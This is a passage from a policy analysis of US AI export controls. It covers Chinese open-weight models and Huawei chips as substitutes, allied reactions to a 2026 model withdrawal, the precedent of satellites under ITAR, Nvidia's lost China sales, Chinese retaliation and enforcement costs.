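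Refusing to export a model may also encourage substitutes. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as free of borders, which they say was no coincidence. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the order could have affected only the timing and the advertising. The order didn't last long enough to show whether a lasting refusal would draw more money into open-weight models.

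### Do chip controls help?

Chip controls limit how many people can use a published model, though they cannot recall it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing Kimi K3 at one byte per weight takes 35 of them. A company serving millions of customers needs many thousands, while a group of hackers needs only a few dozen, far fewer than the roughly 760 H100s at which the November rule on rented compute begins to apply. Chip controls can therefore restrain a national AI industry much more than a small group that wants to misuse an open-weight model.

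The effect of chip controls on training is harder to see in the record. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the controls a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening. That comparison doesn't account for what Chinese companies would have built with all the chips they wanted. Moonshot attributed part of K3.1 Pro's improvement to more compute, and American chips supplied about two-thirds of the new compute that Chinese companies got in 2026. Chinese developers narrowed the gap while the chip controls were leaking heavily, so their progress is weak evidence of how they would do under controls that worked.

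The controls may also have pushed Chinese developers towards publishing their models and using less compute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines how often developers made their own copies of open-source language-model projects, which is usually the first step in adapting them. Around major American policy changes, weekly copying rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. After October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that make models cheaper to adapt and run.

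Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, not proof of cause. China's government had encouraged open-source software since at least 2015, and a Chinese company with few customers abroad has a commercial reason to give its model away. But if the shift is even partly a response to the controls, restricting chip exports has helped produce the free substitutes that make it harder to deny buyers access to AI models.

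Chips also affect who can afford to keep training leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski report in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert suggests that closed developers could pull ahead in some areas by training on feedback from their users, and he thinks the long-run contest depends more on economics than on ability. A Chinese developer short of chips serves fewer customers, so it has less revenue and less feedback for its next model. If Lambert is right, tighter chip controls would lengthen the lead that model controls protect, though the effect could take several generations of models to appear.

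## Do other countries turn to Chinese suppliers of AI?

American controls aimed at China also affect many of Washington's partners, which may need licences to buy chips or may suddenly lose access to a model. In principle they can buy from China instead, as Pakistan did with fighters and several Arab states did with drones. So far they have readily adopted Chinese models but hardly any Chinese AI chips.

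### From three tiers to separate deals

The Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which placed export controls on model weights, also sorted countries into three tiers for buying chips. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, and countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost nothing. Every other country faced a basic cap on imported compute of about 50,000 H100s over three years, although cloud companies that Washington approved could install more.

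The middle tier included NATO members such as Poland. Woodward and Rogoyski note that allies in that tier criticised the rule. The Trump administration dropped the rule and did not replace it with another general framework.

Washington has since bargained separately with some of the largest buyers. Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN, which plans 2,200 megawatts of data centres, has aligned itself with American rules. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework agreement for a five-gigawatt AI campus. At about two kilowatts for each B200, the campus would run 2.5 million of them, or more than six million H100-equivalents. That is more than the 5.2 million that Chinese companies probably wanted in 2026, and far beyond the old allowance. The UAE still has to build most of the campus, and Washington can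 stop the chip shipments at any point.

In July 2025 President Trump also ordered a programme to promote exports of complete AI systems. Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government helps to finance and sell the ones it selects. The programme aims to get other countries to build on American technology before China can offer an equivalent.

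Most governments building their own AI capacity choose American partners. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security in which about 70 per cent of national AI projects had a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners were American.

### Huawei's offers abroad

Huawei has been looking for foreign customers since at least 2025. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand of its older 910B chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not closed a deal. In June 2026, Huawei was also considering deploying its Ascend AI chips in Latin America, according to its cloud chief (Patrick, 2026).

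Malaysia has come closest to buying Chinese AI chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported in September that the government was leaning towards Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to keep national data under its own control. State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. Wang (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the government was considering the Ascend 910C but had not announced a supplier or a number of chips.

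As of early December, there was no public sign that any foreign government had formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. Malaysia and Egypt are the main candidates. Sizov (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, writes that Huawei is competing to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government while American officials prepare a rival bid.

Private customers outside China now have an easier way to try Huawei's chips. On 30 November Huawei's cloud business began renting them clusters of its Ascend 950, two months after it did so at home. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a fault within ten minutes. The claim concerns the weakness that stopped DeepSeek from training R2 on Huawei chips, but foreign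 customers have had only a few days to test it.

### How much Huawei could spare

Huawei could supply Malaysia even if it cannot meet demand at home. At $37,000 each, the price of Huawei's newer 950DT, the whole $494 million would buy about 13,000 chips. That is less than 1 per cent of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Huawei could not fill a Gulf-sized order. Its entire 2026 chip supply is roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents of peak speed, about a seventh of what the UAE's campus could hold, and every chip it exported would leave one fewer for Chinese companies. For at least the next few years, Huawei can win a few symbolic government contracts but cannot replace Nvidia in a country that wants large-scale compute.

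The 910C's lower quality matters less for a project like Malaysia's than for training a leading model. A government that wants to run a finished model on its own records can compensate by using more chips and electricity. Buyers of Chinese drones made a similar choice when they accepted a smaller aircraft that did most of what they wanted from a Reaper.

### The American warning

In May 2025 BIS warned that buying or using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law even outside the United States. It reasoned that Huawei had probably obtained the chips in breach of American controls, and the regulations forbid anyone to buy or use goods they know were obtained that way. The argument is strongest for the 910C, because many of its dies came from TSMC.

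Stan (2026) points out in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that the US warning covered the same Huawei chips that Malaysia later considered. A national telecoms company that needs American software, banks and equipment has good reason to take the warning seriously. But the warning works against the chip controls in one respect, because Chinese AI developers could buy any Ascend chips that Malaysia does not. Washington seems to be concerned about Huawei's future position, since foreign customers would help Huawei improve its software and might stay with it for years.

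Malaysia was considering Huawei more than two months before the November rule required licences for advanced chips going there, so an American refusal cannot explain its interest. A person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that the government saw the choice as purely commercial.

The November rule gives South-East Asian buyers a stronger reason to look for other suppliers. Tanner, in *Nvidia's manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA*, cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, perhaps temporarily. Huawei opened its cloud service to foreign customers days later. The timing was lucky for Huawei, but it was not a response to the rule, because Huawei had announced the timetable in September. Malaysia's first response was to ask Washington what the rule meant for its data centres,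 according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

### Why people use Chinese models

Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese chips. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024. In 2026 they had about 61 per cent of traffic among the most-used models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

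The 61 per cent figure overstates the Chinese models' share of the market. OpenRouter measures tokens, and customers use cheap models for the jobs that need the most tokens. If the Chinese models cost a fifth as much per token as the others, 61 per cent of the tokens would be only 24 per cent of the spending. Many large companies also buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and that use does not appear in OpenRouter's data.

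The US refusal to supply models cannot explain much of the rise in the use of Chinese ones, because Graylin and Rosenwasser published the figure on 1 July, less than three weeks after Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Americans, who could buy any model on the market, also adopted Chinese ones. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American institutions worked with Chinese open models about as much as Chinese researchers did, although these models rarely appear in American patents. People chose Chinese models because they were cheap, good enough and easy to adapt.

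Governments and public bodies have also built on them:

| User | Chinese product | Had Washington refused an American equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Alibaba's Qwen, as the base of its national model | No |
| UAE | Qwen, as the base of K2-Think | No, although American chips needed licences |
| Rio de Janeiro's city government | Qwen, as the base of its own model | Only in the two days before publication |
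| Malaysia | Huawei's chips, under consideration | No |

Graylin and Rosenwasser present Rio's release as a response to the June order, but the city, like Z.ai, must have done the work before then. They make the same claim about the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised its model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The slogan shows what Sakana thought customers were worried about, but not how many switched.

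The UAE has combined American chips with a Chinese model, despite promising Washington that it would limit its cooperation with China. A buyer that takes a model's weights commits to very little, because it does not need the supplier for repairs or spare parts and can replace the model within months. Huawei's chips would tie a buyer to Huawei's software and maintenance for years. Switching models is therefore much easier than switching fighter jets, and switching chips is somewhere in between.

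The chip controls may still have contributed indirectly, if they pushed Chinese companies to make their models cheaper to run and give them away. Buyers in other countries would then have benefited from the restrictions on Chinese developers.

### After the June withdrawal

The 18 days without Anthropic's newest models alarmed allied governments. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026) reports that his AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said the episode would help Europe reduce its dependence. Politicians and others in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands voiced similar fears, and Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that some of them called access to leading models "critical infrastructure".

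Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) describes talks at that week's G7 summit in Évian about guaranteeing "trusted partners" continued access. The Grenada Chronicle reports that the governments released few details, and that the European official Thomas Regnier said any solution should not be "discriminatory against partners". A list of trusted partners would revive the tiers of January 2025, this time for models, and the countries left off it would have the same complaint.

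The response to the shutdown consisted mainly of statements, although Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, interpreted it as a rush towards national AI. Most of the money that governments are spending on their own AI predates June. Britain, for example, launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies in April. Few allied politicians proposed China as the alternative. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* quoted advice to build ties with "technology middle powers" such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and India.

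Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the order undercut Washington's drive to export American AI systems, which already faced other countries' growing desire for independence. A buyer of a complete American package would depend on Washington for its chips, cloud and models all together.

### What smaller countries can manage

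Woodward and Rogoyski think that countries that start with little cannot train models to match the leaders. Even the European Union's planned four or five centres, with about 100,000 chips each, would hold at most about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the 550,000 at the American company SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. The EU would also import the chips.

They recommend a cheaper set of capabilities:

| Capability | Rough cost | Risk it reduces |
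|---|---|---|
| National computers that run open-weight or licensed models for essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
| Legal control over data and the right to audit systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Adapting open-weight models to national languages | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by commercial developers |
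| Staff who can test and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge what a model can do |

They advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model on their own computers as a fallback. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators. At $25,000 each, 64 accelerators would cost $1.6 million, not including servers and staff. Almost any government can afford that, but serving a whole civil service would take many more accelerators.

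They compare the June order with satellite navigation. The mere possibility that the United States could deny other countries its GPS signal persuaded Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Galileo is a good precedent for the political reaction but not for the cost, because a navigation satellite stays useful for years, whereas a national AI model can fall behind within months, and its replacement would cost more to train if it had to match the leaders. Most countries could also probably download a free Chinese model that is better than any they could train themselves. For many of them, the practical choice is therefore between renting American models and running Chinese ones.

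Washington may also try to restrict Chinese open-weight models. In July, after reports that it was considering such limits, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a ban could shut down a hosted service just as the June order shut down Fable 5.

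### China can refuse too

Since 2023, China has reviewed AI models before their public release. Compliance Week argued before the autumn that China could extend this system to exports with only a few additions. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters.

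AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover putting a restricted model on computers abroad, but not using it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The American order of June, by contrast, restricted access even when the weights stayed in the United States. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

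The draft would matter most to a government that wanted a closed Chinese model in its own data centre. Countries that use open weights would notice little at first, but even under simplified licensing, Beijing could refuse to license a future release. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest it might do so if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

A country that had stored Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have the model, but it would become outdated. Closed models had reached its level by the start of September 2026, so if China published nothing better, a country relying on it would be about 16 months behind the best closed models by the end of 2027. The country could switch to an American open-weight model, though Amazon's Ergo was nearly six months behind the closed models when it came out.

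## What do the controls cost the countries that impose them?

When a refused buyer finds another seller, the refusing country's companies lose the order and may lose the customer for good. American drone makers complained of this for years before Washington relaxed its rules. The buyer's government may also retaliate against companies in other industries. These costs are hard to measure because a boom or slump in the market often changes sales far more than the control does.

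### Satellites on the munitions list

Communications satellites are the best-known American example. The US government treated them as munitions from 1976 and moved them to the Commerce Department's dual-use list in 1996. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) traces their return to the munitions list to the failure that year of a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite made by the American company Loral. After an insurance broker insisted on an explanation, Loral allegedly helped the Chinese launch company find the cause without US government approval. Hughes, another American satellite maker, had allegedly done the same after an earlier failure. Officials worried that the advice would help China build better ballistic missiles, and in 1998 Congress ordered satellites back onto the munitions list from March 1999.

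Once the State Department controlled satellites as munitions under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American arms embargo on China covered them too. American companies could no longer sell satellites to China or launch them on Chinese rockets, and their other foreign customers had to wait for State Department licences. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no American parts. Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to American rules and bought European ones, according to The Space Review.

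Estimates of the American share of the world satellite market all show a decline after 1999, but they differ on its size. Hoffner quotes figures from a 2007 study led by the US Air Force's research laboratory, and Breaking Defense quotes figures from CSIS.

| Estimate | Before the 1999 change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force study | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| The Space Review | 83% on average | 50% |
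| CSIS | About 70% | Under 30% by 2008 |

In a survey for the Air Force study, 202 space companies reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of licence refusals and other licensing problems. That is about $590 million a year, or 1 per cent of the industry's revenue and 17 per cent of its foreign sales. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, estimated a much larger loss of $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, along with about 9,000 jobs a year.

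In 2011 State and Defense Department officials tentatively concluded that commercial satellites could, on certain conditions, leave the munitions list without harming national security (Satellite Today, 2011). Satellites returned to the Commerce list in November 2014, but Congress kept the ban on sales to China, which covers even a foreign satellite with a single American part.

### How much did the satellite rule cause?

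Hoffner argues that people overstate the damage. The American share had recovered to 69 per cent by 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. Industry statistics count the revenue from a satellite in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. The 2013 figure therefore reflects orders from about 2010 or earlier, when the rule was in full force.

Because of the same delay, the low figures for 2002 to 2005 reflect orders from around 1999 to 2002. Those years came just after the rule changed, but the telecommunications industry also crashed then and several American satellite companies went bankrupt. World revenue from making satellites had already dropped from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, according to Satellite Today (2000), and that was too early for the new rule to explain much of the fall. Foreign governments also had their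 own reasons to build satellites. CSIS's *Preserving America’s Strength in Satellite Technology* mentions national programmes in Europe, Japan, China and India.

The European substitute also depended more on American suppliers than its makers advertised. A State Department investigation found that the most profitable "ITAR-free" satellite, the Spacebus 4000, had always contained American parts, because several American suppliers had not applied for licences. Its maker, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped its ITAR-free satellites by 2013.

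Hoffner's argument against the largest estimates is convincing, but it does not show that the cost is zero. American companies lost the whole Chinese market, and their share elsewhere might have been higher without the rule. The survey figure of about 1 per cent of revenue is a better measure of the cost than the fall in market share, though it may be too high because the companies that responded wanted looser rules.

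The most lasting harm may be that foreign companies learned to avoid American parts. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, 257 companies said that American rules had encouraged foreign customers to do so.

### Arms companies under embargo

Major international defence companies also saw their revenue fall significantly after arms embargoes, according to *Targeting profits* (Klomp, 2024). Their profits came under pressure as the number of embargoes worldwide increased. How well a company coped depended partly on how diversified it was.

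The losses appeared mainly in countries with a strong rule of law or effective control of corruption. Companies elsewhere may have lost less because they found ways to keep selling. If so, companies' losses are partly a sign that an embargo is working, and companies that lose nothing may be ignoring it.

### Suppliers who lost Chinese customers

The most careful study of American companies is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024). It covers every Chinese organisation on three BIS lists, including the Entity List, and uses supply-chain records to identify their American suppliers. It compares each supplier with similar-sized companies in the same industry that also sold to China but had no listed customers, from three years before a customer's listing to three years after.

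The suppliers stopped selling to companies on the export control lists, as Washington intended. They also broke off 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared further controls, or feared that unlisted customers would pass the goods to listed ones.

The suppliers did not make up for this elsewhere. Over the three years, they gained no significant number of new customers in the United States, allied Asian countries or the European Union.

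| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change relative to similar companies |
|---|---|
| Share price, 20 days after the announcement | Down 2.5% |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

Banks also lent these suppliers less, for shorter periods and at higher interest rates. The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or $130 billion for all 156 suppliers in the stock market sample.

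The $130 billion is a one-time loss of market value across listings from 2010 to 2022, not an annual loss. It may partly reflect investors' fears of controls that never came. The finding about new customers is also uncertain because the supply-chain records come largely from company filings and news reports, which can miss small customers. But the fall in revenue does not depend on those records being complete, and it suggests that the suppliers did fail to replace much of what they lost.

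Nearly all of these listings came before the AI chip controls of October 2022, so they show what happens to a company that loses customers in ordinary times, when it usually has goods to spare. But Nvidia lost its Chinese customers during the greatest shortage of AI chips so far.

### Nvidia's lost sales

Nvidia's clearest loss came in April 2025, when the US government began requiring licences for the H20, the slower chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia (2025) recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and for parts it had promised to buy. It also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one. Adding the charge to the lost sales would count some of the same chips twice, because Nvidia would have had to pay to make them anyway.

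| Quarter ending | Nvidia's total revenue | Data-centre chips sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.6 billion of H20s before the ban |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | No H20s |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | No H20s or H200s |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion of licensed chips |

Nvidia's net profit was $65.3 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026. Licensed sales to China were about 2 per cent of that quarter's revenue, and Nvidia had included none in its forecast. In the fiscal year to January 2026, customers based in China and Hong Kong provided $19.7 billion, or about 9 per cent of revenue, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

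The controls may have cost Nvidia a great deal of business even as it grew quickly. Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. If it had provided the same share in the October quarter, on top of Nvidia's sales to everyone else, Nvidia's revenue would have been $26 billion to $35 billion higher. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that Nvidia could have made all the extra chips and that Beijing would have let them in.

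The true loss depends on how many of the refused chips Nvidia sold to other customers:

Lost sales = (1 − r) × V

Nvidia's lost sales depend on how much Chinese customers would have spent and how much of that other customers replaced. If Chinese customers would have spent $30 billion in the quarter and other customers replaced 90 per cent of it, Nvidia lost $3 billion in sales. If they replaced half, it lost $15 billion.

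At first, Nvidia replaced little of its lost H20 revenue with sales to other customers. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said the leftover stock "cannot be sold or repurposed", as The Decoder reported. Nvidia sold some of it outside China in the next quarter, but Fortune (2025) puts the benefit at only $180 million, or 4 per cent of the charge Nvidia had taken on the stock. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $1.7 billion above its forecast, so other customers replaced at most about a fifth of the $8 billion in lost H20 sales, unless the forecast had already included some of the replacement orders.

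Nvidia had probably replaced a much larger share of its lost H20 sales by 2026. It can't turn a finished H20 into another chip, but within a few months it can use its factory orders and memory supplies for chips that other customers want. In November 2025 Nvidia announced that it had sold out of the chips that cloud companies rent out. The company had lowered its executives' revenue target for the year from $190 billion to $160 billion because of the H20 controls. The Energy Mag (2026) reports that actual revenue was $216 billion, above even the original target.

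### Do lost sales starve research?

Critics of the controls worry mainly about lost research, rather than Nvidia's lost profits. In *Decoupling Risks*, written for ITIF, a Washington think tank, Long (2025) argues that controls reduce American chipmakers' revenue and so their ability to invest in research, which leads to worse products, lower sales and a further loss of ground to competitors. Using a model, Long estimates that they would lose about $77 billion in revenue in the first year if the United States and China stopped trading chips altogether, a much more drastic step than the present controls.

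The controls also leave the Chinese market to Huawei. In an August 2025 filing quoted by Fortune, Nvidia warned that it might be "effectively foreclosed" from selling data-centre chips in China. Morgan Stanley thinks the Chinese market for AI chips could be worth $67 billion by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. That is only about 14 per cent of what Nvidia now earns in a year, but several times Huawei's current revenue from AI chips, so it would pay for a lot of Chinese research.

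Nvidia's accounts do not support the claim that losing Chinese sales holds back its research. Nvidia reported that its research spending rose 58 per cent to $6.3 billion in the quarter to April 2026, when it shipped no H20 or H200 chips to China. In the October quarter it spent $28.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks, three times its operating expenses, which include research. Money from more Chinese sales would probably have gone mostly to shareholders.

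The argument is more persuasive for companies without Nvidia's profits. Crosignani and colleagues found that affected suppliers cut jobs but not capital spending, which suggests that they did not give up on long-term investment, though the study did not measure research spending. Nvidia could also lose Chinese developers' help in improving its software, which money cannot easily replace.

### How to tell who is right

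The cost depends mostly on how long the chip shortage lasts. While Nvidia can sell every chip it can make, turning away Chinese orders costs it little, and filling them would mostly make other customers wait longer. Once supply catches up with demand, each refused order is a lost sale. Prices, delivery times and unsold stock would show when that happens.

Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which makes the timing of the controls more important. If demand for AI fell outside China, Nvidia would have to pay for parts it could not use, and Chinese customers would become very valuable. The satellite rule took effect just before a slump, so critics probably blamed it for too much. The chip controls took effect just before a boom, so their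 supporters may be underestimating their cost.

Researchers could test the claim about research by repeating the New York Fed comparison for the years after October 2022, with research spending as the outcome. Makers of chipmaking tools would be a good group to study because they are less able than Nvidia to rely on a shortage of AI chips, and Dutch and Japanese rivals can take some of their Chinese sales.

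The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the October quarter suggests that, at least for now, some Chinese customers would come back when both governments allow it.

Even a large commercial loss would not settle whether the controls are worth having. A Federal Reserve working paper, *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, models a government that cares only about how much its people can consume, and finds no reason for it to impose controls. A reason appears only when the government also values national security. The commercial loss is the price of that security, so a fair judgment also has to consider how much compute the controls kept from China.

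### Chinese retaliation

China has responded by restricting materials that American industry needs. In December 2024, the day after Washington announced its limits on HBM, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, infrared equipment and ammunition. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made from them. Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets in electric motors and guided weapons. Within weeks, shortages had stopped some car production in the United States and Europe.

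The April measure was a response to American tariffs, so the chip controls did little to cause those stoppages. Export controls were more closely linked to China's retaliation that autumn. In September 2025 Washington extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In October China widened its rare-earth controls and claimed authority over some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material, much as the United States does with foreign chips made using American tools. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures, so retaliation loosened the American controls as well as disrupting trade.

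China's controls face the same problem as American ones, since buyers who are cut off have a reason to pay for mines and magnet factories elsewhere. Those take years to build, though, and China can do a lot of damage in the meantime.

Chinese regulators have also reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia broke the terms on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Game Industry Library (2026) reports that the alleged breach was selling weaker products in China to comply with American rules. Nvidia could face fines and restrictions as a result.

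### Friction with allies

Much of the business that American companies lose goes to companies in allied countries. In Long's model of a complete break with China, South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms gain $62 billion of the $77 billion that American firms lose, while firms in mainland China gain only $9 billion. In actual sales, Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American companies that supplied listed Chinese firms earned more after the listings, especially if they were based in allied countries. For several years ASML sold lithography machines to Chinese companies that could no longer buy American equipment.

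These gains cause friction because Washington asks its allies to give them up. The United States sees an ally that keeps selling as undercutting the control, while the Netherlands and Japan see Washington asking their companies to pay for an American policy. CEPA also points out that the American executive can impose controls quickly and by itself, while the European Union's system of government makes joint action harder. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 added another grievance because allied customers lost a service without having any say.

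### Enforcement budgets

The controls cost companies far more than they cost the government to enforce. The $450 million the administration requested for BIS would cover licensing as well as inspectors, and Nvidia earns that much in less than half a day. The same amount would buy about 18,000 H100s at $25,000 each, while smugglers probably brought the equivalent of 480,000 H100s into China in 2025.

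Subsidies can cost much more than enforcement. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that controls may need to come with policies that increase domestic demand for the products companies can no longer export. Their example is the CHIPS Act of 2022, which authorised $280 billion for research and chip manufacturing. Congress had other reasons to pass it, so only a small part of that sum could count as a cost of export controls.

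Companies do much of the enforcement themselves, and they often go further than the law requires. A supplier can be liable if its customer passes goods on to a listed company, so dropping a legitimate Chinese customer may be safer than investigating one. A better-funded BIS could reduce these lost sales by telling sellers which customers it has already checked.
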